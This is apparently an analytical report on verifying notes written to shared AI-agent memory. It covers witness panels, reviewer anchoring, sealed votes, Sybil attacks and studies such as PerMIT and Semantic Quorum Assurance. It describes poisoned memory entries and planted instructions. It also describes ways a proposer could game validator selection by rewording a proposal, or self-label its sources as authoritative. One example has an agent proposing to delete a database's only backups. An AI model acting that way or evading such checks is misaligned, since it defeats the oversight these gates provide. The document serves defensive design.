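Across 553 probes in which the store held one false belief and no true one, readers repeated the false belief 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Readers were told to use only the store, so they had no evidence against the belief, and their answers don't show how a reader with other sources would behave. Still, an agent that consults the payment team's notes to avoid rereading the documentation is in much the same position.

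When the store held one true belief alongside the false one, readers gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 probes and mentioned both answers in another 29%. This protection appeared in the one type of scenario where an official source later confirmed the truth. A gate that rejects true claims can therefore make a false claim more dangerous, because it excludes the entry that would have contradicted the false one. The benchmark allowed policies to withdraw beliefs, but none did, so all 1,695 false beliefs they admitted remained in the store.

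The benchmark offers less support for the idea that repetition itself brings more false claims into the store. Li and colleagues reran the basic scenarios under the policy of sharing everything, but stopped the agents from reading the store. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 then proposed 2.2 claims per scenario instead of 8.3, so reading the store had prompted about three-quarters of what they wrote. The number of false claims written fell only from 28 to 27. But this policy promotes everything, so it admits a false note the first time, without any support. Repetition should matter more with a gate that counts supporting statements, and nobody has yet run this comparison with one.

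### Why source type did better

The source-type gate promotes a claim if it has recent support from an authoritative source and no evidence contradicts it. It abstains if there is an unresolved contradiction and otherwise waits. Because the gate does not count supporters, copying or rewording a false claim from an ordinary web page does not help it pass. A true claim can pass with only one official source. Readers therefore gave more true answers and fewer false ones under this gate than under the independent-source vote.

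The gate depends on the labels being correct and authoritative sources being right. When Li and colleagues labelled the reworded false copy as an official register document instead of web text, the share of readers giving the false answer rose from zero to 70%. The gate also needs an authoritative source to exist. Readers gave the true answer 90% of the time in two types of scenario that supplied such a source, but never in the type that combined a background fact with a later document.

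The outdated payment page would probably count as authoritative, because it is the company's own documentation. Only the recency requirement could stop the false note, and that depends on an accurate date. The proposer also must not choose the label, because an agent that could mark its own source as official would in effect be approving its own claim.

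## Choosing witnesses and keeping their judgements separate

The payment team still has to decide who will judge the note, even when the sources are correctly labelled. If five copies of one model read the same page and see one another's votes, they share almost every possible cause of error. The team can vary five things about the witnesses.

| What differs between witnesses | Common cause of error it removes | What it leaves |
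|---|---|---|
| Model | Habits and gaps of one particular model | Beliefs that many models acquired in training |
| Context | The proposer's reasoning, and instructions planted in its session | The model's own mistaken beliefs |
| Evidence | Reliance on one outdated or false document | Documents with a hidden common origin, and misreadings |
| Role | Everyone examining the same aspect of the claim | Facts that none of the witnesses knows |
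| Order in which judgements become known | Copying and deference | Mistakes that each witness makes alone |

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) names four ways a reviewer can be independent of the author whose work it reviews. A reviewer has context independence if it has not seen the conversation that produced the work, temporal independence if it has no memory of earlier reviews, structural independence if it is not subordinate to the author, and model independence if it runs on a different model. The list does not cover the evidence each reviewer reads.

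In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), AI judges had to detect out-of-date documents. When they also received an incomplete record of the documents' status, they missed cases they had caught from the texts alone. Warning Gemini and GPT-5.5 that the record was incomplete restored most or all of those catches, but it also brought back the false alarms. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other. With only 24 test pairs, the study could have missed small effects. Still, the payment team could give one witness the version record, another only the documentation, and a third the test system, so that a gap in the record cannot mislead all three.

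A role tells a witness what to look for. Song had three models from different families audit two software libraries as an attacker, a defender and a system architect. One model in two different roles shared 22.8% of its findings on average, while two models in the same role shared 15.2%. Changing the role therefore changed the findings, but changing the model changed them more. Nobody checked whether the findings were real flaws, so some of the variety may come from different false alarms.

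### Another model or another look

Song's main experiment compared reviewers on work with known errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. According to Song's logs, the model then planted 150 errors, five in each piece, such as a wrong fact or an internal contradiction. Ten arrangements of reviewers each went through all 30 pieces three times, for 900 sessions. The F1 score in the table is high only if a reviewer finds many of the planted errors and reports few other problems.

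| Reviewer | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Claude, in the conversation where it wrote the work | 27.1% |
| Claude, reviewing a second time in that conversation | 21.7% |
| Claude, in a new session with only the work | 28.6% |
| Claude, in a new session with the work and the original request | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with or without the request | 32.1–32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with or without the request | 26.8–29.0% |
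| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without the request | 24.0–27.0% |

A new session was only 1.5 percentage points better than self-review, which was not a statistically significant difference. Only the repeated review differed significantly from the new session, and it was worse. Using a new session also hardly changed which errors Claude found. Findings from a new session and self-review overlapped by 59.9%, compared with 52.2% for two new sessions. The experiment did not test whether a new session protects a witness from planted instructions.

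Song then combined reviews in pairs. One review by Claude in a new session found 56 of the planted errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude together found 64, or 42.7%. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, the pair would have found about 96. Their error correlation, as the term is used for the earlier studies of shared mistakes, was about 0.31.

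The gain may have come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its difference from Claude. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the second review in the Claude pair found at most 37, while GPT-5.4 found 64. Replacing a weak second review with a strong one would help even if the two reviewers had similar blind spots. On the pieces where no session had failed, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment did not compare equally capable reviewers that differed only in their similarity to Claude, so it could not separate the effect of capability from that of independence.

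Scores also depended on the kind of work. On tutorials, every arrangement with an outside model scored higher than every arrangement with Claude. On code, Claude in a new session scored highest. An automatic classification attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in 136 of those the reviewer had dismissed a feature or tool as non-existent. A witness with no information about the new payment system might likewise reject a true note about it.

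The records behind these results are weak. Song has no raw output from Claude's reviews, only files that another Claude session transcribed. Song discarded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and treats the remaining Claude records as unverified. The program that matched findings to planted errors looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. The 56.7% was also the best result among the mixed pairs, and the lowest was 44.7%. Pairs of Claude reviews ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%. When Song repeated the comparison on public data from another test, the mixed pair had no clear advantage.

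### When a witness sees an earlier verdict

Differences between witnesses help little if one witness follows another's verdict. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a random number below 4 as its earlier score. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14, while Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed. That prompt also included an attempt number, so the earlier score may not account for the whole effect.

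Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect on real decisions about whether messaging campaigns followed the rules. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 cases that an older classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them when it did not see the classifier's answer, but only 11.3% when it did. For another 219 cases, which the classifier had got right, the researchers supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these correctly without a label, but switched to the wrong answer on 17 of those 167 (10.2%) when it saw the wrong label.

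A warning to disregard earlier results reduced these changes to 4.3%, but it did not reduce the overall effect in a separate scoring test, where asking the model to reason step by step made the effect larger. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is the more reliable safeguard.

Verdicts on other claims can also influence a witness. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the recorded outcomes of past cases and the facts of those cases moved a model's decisions in opposite directions. If a witness judges ten notes in one session, the first nine may therefore affect its verdict on the tenth, so each note should have its own session.

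This complicates the earlier suggestion that a gate could show a new panel how previous panels voted on a resubmitted note. The new panel might reject the note because earlier panels did, even if the proposer has since corrected it. A better design would have the gate count the attempts and raise the threshold, and show the panel the earlier panels' reasons only after it has voted.

### Commit first, reveal later

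Sealed judgements put this separation into practice. Each witness records its verdict before it can see anyone else's. If everyone trusts the gate, the gate can simply hide the votes until the last one arrives. Otherwise, the witnesses can use a cryptographic commitment:

1. Each witness writes down its name, the version of the note, its verdict and a long secret random number, and publishes a hash of the whole record.
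2. Once every hash is in, or a deadline has passed, the witnesses publish the records themselves.
3. The gate recomputes the hashes and rejects any record that does not match.

Without the random number, anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. Including the name stops a witness from copying another witness's hash and, later, the revealed record. A witness that commits but never reveals has not voted. The procedure cannot stop witnesses from conferring privately before they commit.

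*The Civilization Framework* also seals the proposer's conclusion. The message to the witness has two layers. The first states only the question, such as what happens when someone retries a failed payment. The second contains the proposer's evidence and answer, and the witness opens it only after recording its own answer.

The same work tested the effect of order by giving Claude Opus 5 difficult factual questions and a false answer that supposedly came from another agent. When the model could search the web but not open pages or run code, it adopted the false answer in 54.2% of trials if it saw that answer first, and in 31.6% if it had already sealed its own. When it could also open pages and run code, it adopted a false answer it saw first in only 4.2% of trials. Labelling the false answer as an unverified hypothesis reduced adoption only from 54.2% to 49.5%.

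The model was right 34.0% of the time when it saw the false answer first and 32.5% of the time when it worked alone. But after it saw the false answer, many of its wrong answers were identical, so they could add up to a quorum.

The model sealed 209 answers using search alone, and none of them was the false answer. After the reveal, it switched to the false answer in 66 cases, though in 64 of these it had already sealed a different wrong answer. Sealing therefore protects a quorum only if the gate counts the sealed answers, not the revised ones.

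These results are exploratory. The model exceeded its limit on tool calls too often, so the experiment failed one of the checks planned in advance. The prompts also differed in length, and the experiment used only questions that the model could not reliably answer from memory.

Sealing withholds useful information when the first answer is right. In the same experiment, seeing a correct answer first raised accuracy with search alone from 32.5% to 99.5%. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s to collect expert opinion, is meant to combine independent judgement with the benefit of sharing answers. Experts first answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their own answers over further rounds.

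A gate could use the first round as its vote and later rounds to find out why witnesses disagreed. Suppose one witness rejects the payment note because it found the current documentation, and the other four then change their verdicts. Their agreement is useful, but it doesn't add four independent findings. A new panel could provide independent findings if it received the current documentation from the start and didn't see the first panel's verdicts.

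#### Drawing the panel at random

A gate can choose its witnesses at random, as Clark and Wilson suggest for people. Suppose an attacker controls three of 15 eligible witnesses, and the rule requires approval from three members of a five-witness panel. If the attacker can choose the panel, they can put all three on it and win approval. If the gate draws the panel at random, all three are on it only 2.2% of the time. The gate should make the draw after it has fixed the text of the note, and should keep the same panel if the proposer resubmits the note with trivial changes. Otherwise the proposer can keep trying for a better draw.

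A random draw does not guarantee variety, so the gate can limit the draw to panels that meet its requirements for difference.

### Semantic Quorum Assurance as a working example

Semantic Quorum Assurance, He and Yu's system for vetting changes to cloud infrastructure, combines several of these measures. In one example, an agent needs to free disk space and finds a backup folder named "active". It assumes the folder holds unfinished backups and proposes deleting the contents, which are the database's only usable restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it. The system handles such a proposal in seven steps.

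1. The agent submits the change and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, along with a log of its observations, tool results and reasons.
2. The system scores the risk on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It selects validators one at a time. It prefers those with greater authority in the area, a different model or role, or a veto role that the panel needs. It skips any whose measured error correlation with a member exceeds a limit, which becomes stricter as the risk rises. If no suitable panel exists, it rejects the change or refers it elsewhere.
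4. Each validator works in an isolated container without network access, using a read-only copy of the relevant system state.
5. Each validator signs a vote that includes hashes of the proposal and evidence and the number of the current system state.
6. The system adds up the approvals, weighting each by the validator's authority and by a confidence score based partly on its past accuracy. The total must reach a threshold that rises with the risk, and a confident rejection from a designated role, such as the backup reviewer, blocks the change.
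7. A separate gate repeats the selection, checks the signatures and votes, and confirms that the system state has not changed. Only then can the change go ahead.

The risk score is

$$R = 1 - (1 - R_{\text{base}})(1 - \eta U).$$

Here *R*<sub>base</sub>, the base risk, is the highest of three scores, which rate the change's combined reach and privilege, its irreversibility, and the sensitivity of the data. *U* measures how incomplete or stale the evidence is, and operators set its weight, η. With a base risk of 0.4, an uncertainty of 0.5 and η = 1, the risk is 0.7. Because the base risk is the highest score and not the average, an irreversible deletion remains risky even if no sensitive data is involved.

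Isolation stops validators from copying one another, but they all read the proposer's log and reasons, and the system fetches the rest of their evidence. They can therefore still share the proposer's misunderstanding or rely on the same false measurement.

The system also chooses its panels by a deterministic rule rather than at random, so the gate can detect a substituted validator. But the rule breaks ties using a hash of the proposal, so a proposer that knew the list of validators and the settings might reword a proposal until the hash broke ties in its favour.

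#### How well it worked

He and Yu tested a prototype on scenarios they generated from templates. The final test had 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes, and each arrangement judged every change five times.

| Arrangement | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel running on one compact model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
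| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full system without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full system without diversity requirements | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Full system with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The full system's 0.3% corresponds to about two approvals in 600 trials. The median validation time was 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes, which had two validators, and 4.12 seconds for high-risk changes, which had seven. These delays are acceptable for a database migration or a note in a shared memory, but not for decisions that a system makes thousands of times a second.

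The fall from 18.5% to 0.3% reflects both the added witnesses and the end of self-approval, because the single validator was also the proposer. Model size may also affect the comparison with the panel of similar models, because every member of that panel ran on the compact model, while the full system could also use larger ones.

He and Yu wrote the scenarios and the validators' roles, and checked the labels themselves. The roles included a backup reviewer, and the dangerous changes included deleting the only backup, so specialised roles may have helped so much partly because they matched the scenarios. The main results also leave out 40 ambiguous scenarios, 30 of them from the final test, in which important evidence was missing and a cautious validator should have rejected the change or asked for help. The reported error rates therefore do not cover this kind of ambiguity, which will be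 common in real proposals.

### A strong witness or a different one

He and Yu also ran a simulation that varied the correlation between validators' errors. When the errors were fully correlated, the full system approved 8.4% of unsafe changes, while the panel of compact models approved 21.0%. That difference must come from better validators or from the weights and vetoes, because neither group's errors were independent. Independence also matters, since making the compact models' errors independent reduced the share of unsafe changes they approved from 21.0% to 4.9%.

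The compact panel's actual result was 21.0%, the same as with fully correlated errors, so running that model several times seems to have added almost nothing.

A designer choosing a second witness often has to trade accuracy against independence from the first. Suppose the first witness approves 10% of false notes and 95% of true ones, and a note needs both approvals. One candidate is equally accurate, but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first witness's errors. The other candidate's errors are independent of the first witness's, but it approves 40% of false notes and only 80% of true ones.

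| Second witness | False notes promoted | True notes promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Strong but similar | 5.5% | 92.6% |
| Weaker but independent | 4.0% | 76.0% |

The weaker witness slightly lowers false promotions but blocks many more true notes. If it approved 60% of false notes instead of 40%, the pair would promote 6% of them, and the strong candidate would be better both at blocking false notes and at passing true ones. The strong candidate repeats 55% of the first witness's false approvals, so an independent candidate catches more of them only if it approves less than 55% of false notes.

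A strict correlation limit can therefore exclude the better candidate. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.56 among three leading models, so a limit of 0.5 might keep those models off the same panel and force the gate to accept weaker ones.

Low overlap can also be misleading, because a reviewer that finds few errors will usually share few findings with any other reviewer. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash's findings had a 36.5% overlap with Claude's, compared with 46.1% for GPT-5.4's. But Flash found only 20% to 24% of the planted errors in an average session, while GPT-5.4 found 38% to 40%.

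The payment team can extend its test with known false notes to compare candidates. For each candidate, it should count the false notes that the current panel approves but the candidate rejects, and the true notes that the candidate would block.

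## Stopping one actor from holding several votes

Choosing and testing witnesses helps only if they are separate parties. If anyone can register an agent with the payment team, drawing the panel at random offers little protection. In the earlier example, an attacker who controlled three of the 15 eligible witnesses won a random panel only 2.2% of the time. If the attacker registers another 15 agents, the attacker controls 18 of the 30 witnesses and wins about 70% of the time.

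One actor can cast several votes by presenting several identities, because a gate can check only the identities, such as names or keys, and not the actors behind them. Douceur named this a Sybil attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and showed that, without a central authority to certify identities, it is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

### Why a gate can't count strangers by itself

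Without an authority, a gate can test newcomers itself or accept the word of members it has already admitted. Douceur examined both.

The gate could test newcomers by giving each one a task that occupies a whole machine, such as a computational puzzle with a time limit. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can pass as 50 members. The gate also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise a single machine can pass the test under any number of names, one after another.

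Vouching has similar problems. If three members can admit a newcomer, an attacker with three identities can admit any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak machine can gain several identities if members test newcomers at different times. With 12 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each of four groups of three and get all four admitted.

AI agents make this problem worse because copies of one agent are the easiest identities to create. An actor can add a voter by opening another session on the same model, without finding another person or convincingly impersonating one. One program can also answer under five names in turn.

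Most systems therefore rely on an authority, sometimes without their designers realising it. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified machines by their internet addresses, and so relied on whoever allocated the addresses. A change to the addressing system, planned for unrelated reasons, would have weakened that protection. A payment team that allows one agent per company email address also relies on whoever issues the addresses. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification or described the problem without solving it.

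### What a voting rule really counts

"One vote each" can refer to several different things.

| What the rule counts | How one actor can still get a second vote |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Open another account |
| Keys | Generate another signing key |
| Model copies | Start another session |
| Operators | Register another company, or use a partner's agents |
| People | Enrol twice, or tell a colleague how to vote |

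Allowing only one vote per operator or person makes extra votes harder to get, but someone has to check who the voters are. It also doesn't make their errors independent, since five companies or five people may all rely on the same model.

### Drafts that require different people

Two Internet-Drafts from 2026 set out rules for approval by several people. Both are individual submissions from companies developing the protocols, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted either as a standard. Each draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it.

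*counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026) lets an agent propose an action but never authorise it. Each approver signs with a personal key that the coordinating service doesn't hold, so an attacker who takes over the service cannot forge approvals. Repeated approvals by one approver count once, and a single rejection ends the request. If the rule requires more than one approval, silence can never count as consent. A registry records which key belongs to whom, and the organisation must attest each entry with a key separate from the service's.

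In Schrock's (2026) *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, the program also compares the keys. By default, the approvers must have different names, and none may be the party that initiated the request. Their keys must always differ, which catches someone who enrols one device under two names. The setting is called "distinct humans", but the program compares enrolled names and keys, so it doesn't catch someone who enrols two devices under two names. Schrock acknowledges this and leaves the problem to whoever enrols approvers.

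The September version of the draft also corrects a mistake. Some actions need approvals in a fixed order, and previous versions claimed to prove that each approver had signed after the previous one, but someone could prepare all the texts in advance and have the approvers sign them in reverse order. Each approver now signs a hash of the previous approval, including its signature, so the later approval cannot be signed first. This doesn't prove that the later approver read or understood the earlier approval.

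Schrock suggests showing each approver the earlier decisions when the stakes are high, partly because a dishonest coordinator might describe the action differently to different people. But the experiments on showing earlier verdicts suggest that a later approver may follow the first. The gate can instead compare the texts the approvers signed and hide each approver's decision from the others.

No limit on identities helps if an attacker deceives or takes over validators that already have a legitimate vote.

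### Log witnesses and conflicting histories

The record of votes can also be misleading. The log's operator could show the payment team a history in which the note failed and another team one in which it passed, and each version might be complete and correctly signed.

In many logs, each entry includes a hash of the previous one. Anyone who kept an earlier hash can then detect a later change. Kumaresan points out that such a chain is only as trustworthy as the hash the reader kept. Two teams that received different histories from the start won't notice until they compare them.

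Log witnesses make this comparison for readers. After an update, the log publishes a short summary with the number of entries and a hash that depends on all of them. Each log witness stores the last summary it signed and requests proof that the new history only adds entries to the old one. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new summary. Readers accept a summary only if it carries signatures from a quorum of log witnesses.

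With five log witnesses and a quorum of four, two conflicting histories need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. With a quorum of three, one dishonest witness could be enough to get both histories accepted. Byzantine quorums rely on the same kind of overlap. In 2016, Syta and colleagues proposed that a large and varied group of witnesses sign an authority's statements before anyone accepts them. Public witness networks were running in 2025 and 2026.

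Log witnesses need protection from Sybil attacks too, because an operator that secretly runs three of the five witnesses can get both histories signed. Readers of the log therefore have to decide in advance whose signatures count.

Even an honest quorum of log witnesses establishes only that everyone sees the same history. If the gate promotes the false payment note, the witnesses will sign a history containing it, because they don't check whether failed payments can safely be retried.

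Registries that list agents' addresses and keys can mislead in the same way. *Multi-Source Corroboration for AI Agent Discovery* (Chandra, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, proposes asking several registries about the same agent and comparing the answers. This can reveal a registry that leaves out a record or gives different answers to different people. For example, it might give the gate one key for the payments specialist and an auditor another. A signature on a single record can't reveal either problem.

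The procedure also queries a registry from different places, such as two countries, but counts its answers as one source. If those answers differ, that is evidence against the registry. A failed request doesn't count as a report that the agent is missing, and with fewer than two usable answers the result is "insufficient" rather than agreement. Because updates take time to spread, a disagreement remains "suspected" until a later check finds it again. As with log witnesses, agreement shows only that the answers are consistent, since two registries that copied the same false record would also agree.

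### How PerMIT handles approvals and disputes

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines a limit on identities with votes on exact text. Agents share a memory in which material from websites and tools starts out untrusted. Before an agent can use an entry with a sensitive tool such as email, the agent's user or a verifying model must approve the exact text for that tool. That approval also counts as a vote to promote the entry for everyone.

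1. The first logged decision by each identity on an exact text is the only one that can add a vote for promotion. A later approval adds nothing, but a later rejection can still trigger a dispute.
2. The entry needs *N* approvals for the same tool. In the main simulations *N* is 10, and the approvals must come from at least two groups of identities, such as different organisations, with no more than five from each.
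3. Promotion takes place only at the end of a waiting period. A valid rejection before then freezes it and puts a warning on the entry.
4. The next users who need the entry form a panel of up to 31. They must be eligible to serve and must not already have a logged decision on the text. Twenty acceptances lift the freeze, while 12 rejections remove the entry from the shared memory. Thirty-one votes always produce exactly one of these results.
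5. An entry that the panel clears still needs its 10 approvals, though the panel's acceptances can count towards them.

One dishonest user therefore cannot delete a good entry, but can delay it.

#### The limit on promoting a poisoned entry

An attacker's poisoned entry can pass in two ways. Either nobody rejects it before it has enough approvals, or somebody does and the panel wrongly clears it. Jiang and colleagues add the limits for the two routes:

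$$P(\text{promotion}) \le (1-q_{\text{pre}})^{N-f} + \sum_{h=m-f_s}^{k-f_s}\binom{k-f_s}{h}(1-q_{\text{pan}})^h q_{\text{pan}}^{\,k-f_s-h}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *q*<sub>pre</sub> | Lowest probability that an honest reviewer rejects the entry before a dispute | 0.6 |
| *q*<sub>pan</sub> | Lowest probability that an honest panel member rejects it | 0.6 |
| *N* | Approvals required for promotion | 10 |
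| *f* | Identities the attacker ever controls | 2 |
| *k* | Maximum number of panel votes | 31 |
| *m* | Acceptances needed to clear the entry | 20 |
| *f*<sub>s</sub> | The attacker's identities that can serve on a panel | 1 |
| *h* | Honest panel members who accept the entry | 19 to 30 |

On the first route, the attacker supplies two approvals, so eight honest reviewers must all miss the problem. The probability is 0.4⁸, or 0.066%. On the second, the attacker supplies one acceptance, so at least 19 of the other 30 panel members must wrongly accept the entry. If each does so 40% of the time, the probability is 0.830%. The two probabilities add up to 0.896%, so the attacker succeeds at most about once in 112 attempts.

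That limit applies to each attempt. For 100 attempts, adding the limits together guarantees only that the chance of at least one success is below 90%. The system restricts how often each identity can submit entries, but each vote applies only to an exact text, so rewording an entry gives an attacker another chance that all the reviewers will be wrong.

The calculation also depends on keeping *f* small. If the attacker has six identities instead of two, the first term rises from 0.066% to 2.6%. With ten, the attacker can fill the quorum alone, so the quorum offers no protection. Jiang and colleagues assume that an outside authority attests identities, so their system doesn't itself solve the Sybil problem.

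#### Why a larger quorum soon stops helping

The formula's second term doesn't contain *N*. A larger quorum gives honest reviewers more chances to reject a poisoned entry, but a rejection sends the entry to the panel, which may clear it. The table shows the formula's results for a fixed panel size and threshold.

| Poisoned entries each honest reviewer catches | Limit with *N* = 10 | Limit with *N* = 20 |
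|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 0.90% | 0.83% |
| 70% | 0.023% | 0.016% |

Doubling the quorum hardly changes the result, but raising the catch rate from 60% to 70% reduces the limit by a factor of almost 40. Quorum size matters more when the quorum is very small. In one comparison, where reviewers caught 40% before a dispute and 60% on the panel, increasing *N* from 3 to 14 cut the limit from about 61% to 1%.

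A stricter panel would also lower the limit, but it would remove more good entries. Jiang and colleagues chose 20 acceptances because that number kept both kinds of panel error below 1% with reviewers who accept good entries 90% of the time.

The catch rate has to be that of the weakest honest reviewers the attacker can target, since an attacker will look for them. It also has to hold after any sequence of earlier votes, which is hard to achieve when reviewers share errors. Suppose all honest reviewers cast one common vote with probability 0.4, as in the earlier model, and otherwise vote independently. Each still catches 60% of poisoned entries overall. But once seven of them have approved a poisoned entry, they are very probably sharing a mistake, and the chance that the eighth catches it is less than 0.4%. The common vote would promote at least 16% of poisoned entries, however large the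 quorum or the panel. In the simulations, correlated verdicts also increased both false promotions and wrongful removals.

A catch rate of 60% may be optimistic for some models. The small models that Jin and colleagues tested rejected only 29% of their own wrong answers about medical images. At that rate the two terms add up to 93%, and the panel no longer meets a condition of the proof. Spotting a planted instruction may be easier than spotting a wrong diagnosis, so a team would have to measure the rate on its own material.

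#### Proof, simulation and a small live test

Jiang and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify the central guarantees for one user's memory, which cover how untrusted text can reach the agent and its tools. They proved the limit on promotion in the shared memory by hand, without a machine check.

A simulation then ran five billion attempts at promotion. None of the nine attack strategies exceeded the limit when reviewers caught 50%, 60% or 70% of poisoned entries. Those catch rates were assumptions, so the simulation tested the voting procedure but not whether real reviewers can reach them. In a separate simulation of 120 users, sharing approvals cut the number of required approvals by an average of 2.36 per user, or 38%.

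The live test used groups of 12 to 90 agents that solved telecom support problems and shared what they learned. Each group size was run once with each of three models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. The researchers submitted 12 entries containing direct attacks, and the groups promoted none. Even if these were 12 independent trials, a true success rate as high as 22% would be consistent with that result. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and the researchers left tests of attackers who adapt to real reviewers for future work.

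Each run used one model family for all the work, from writing entries to reviewing them, so the reviewers probably shared many weaknesses even though they voted separately. The smallest groups had only 12 agents and could not complete the dispute procedure, which required 20 acceptances.

The 12 attacks do not show how the system would treat an honest mistake like the payment note. In PerMIT, "trusted" means that someone authorised the text, and the researchers acknowledge that shared memories may still contain inaccurate or invented claims.

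Filtering may also have held back useful knowledge. In the 90-agent groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65 on new tasks without shared notes, 0.80 with the promoted notes and 0.88 with an unfiltered collection. The other two models also scored higher with the unfiltered notes than with the promoted ones. The collections differed in length and content. The comparison included no attacks, so it does not measure how much harm the filter might have prevented.

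## Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Even if each person gets one vote and no one uses fake identities, a majority that shares a political outlook can promote a claim that no one else believes. PerMIT requires approvals from at least two groups, but someone has to define the groups in advance. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), instead infers from past votes who usually disagrees with whom.

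Volunteers write short notes, with sources, about posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". According to X's help page, a note appears publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful, and the company's teams cannot edit it. The system began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar ones.

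Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to write notes too. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the interface, which X's staff designed. A program can request posts, test a draft, submit a note, delete it, and look up its status and ratings, but it cannot rate notes. Analytics India Magazine reported the same restriction at the launch, and *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour. AI programs can therefore act as proposers, while all the ratifiers are human.

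### How the score separates quality from viewpoint

The algorithm first turns the three ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0. It then models the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as a sum of four terms:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here μ is the overall average, *i*<sub>u</sub> is the rater's leniency and *i*<sub>n</sub> is the note's quality. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, so it raises the expected rating when the two match and lowers it when they clash. The algorithm uses no labels for anyone's politics. It searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, and Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that each rater's viewpoint number corresponds closely to their position on the political left-right spectrum.

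X shows a note only if its quality term is high enough. An unofficial copy of X's scoring file *sourcecode/scoring/mf_group_scorer.py* sets this threshold at 0.40 for models that score notes within particular groups of users.

Suppose the general average is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. The ratings for the two notes in the table are invented.

| | Note A | Note B |
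|---|---|---|
| Raters with viewpoint +1 | 40 helpful | 4 helpful, 1 somewhat helpful |
| Raters with viewpoint −1 | 5 not helpful | 4 helpful, 1 not helpful |
| Share of raters who chose "helpful" | 89% | 80% |
| Average rating on each side | 1.0 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.8 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Note's quality | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

For note A, the model's equations are 0.4 + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>n</sub> = 1 for one side and 0.4 + *i*<sub>n</sub> − *f*<sub>n</sub> = 0 for the other. Adding them gives a quality, *i*<sub>n</sub>, of 0.1, and the note's viewpoint, *f*<sub>n</sub>, accounts for the rest of its popularity. Another 1,000 approvals from the first side would not change the quality. Note B has only eight "helpful" ratings, but they come from both sides.

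The real calculation also pulls every note's quality towards zero. Li and Bakker point out that this pull is equally strong for all notes, so it affects those with few ratings most. If it had the same effect as one extra rating that implied a quality of zero, note B's score would fall from 0.45 to 0.41, just enough to pass. A note with only four ratings, three "helpful" and one "somewhat helpful", would fall from 0.475 to 0.38 and fail, even though its average rating was higher than note B's. Miller and colleagues find that, in practice, a note generally needs at least ten ratings before X shows it.

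*Contributor scores*, an older page of X's documentation, says that a newcomer's ratings cannot affect a note until the newcomer has made ten of them, and that ratings from contributors whose own record of helpfulness is too low do not count.

### Opposed raters and unrelated raters

A simple vote count would have promoted note A. A panel of independent raters might have too, if most of them were on the same side. The earlier designs relied on witnesses whose errors were independent, whereas Community Notes relies on agreement between raters who usually err in opposite directions.

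Suppose raters approve 60% of false notes that favour their own side and 10% of those that favour the other, and that false notes favour each side equally often. Each rater then approves 35% of false notes overall. Two raters from the same side would both approve 18.5% of them, two raters with unrelated errors 12.3%, and two raters from opposite sides only 6%. The errors of the opposite-side pair have a correlation of −0.27, so by the formula for the effective number of witnesses, the pair counts as about 2.8 independent witnesses.

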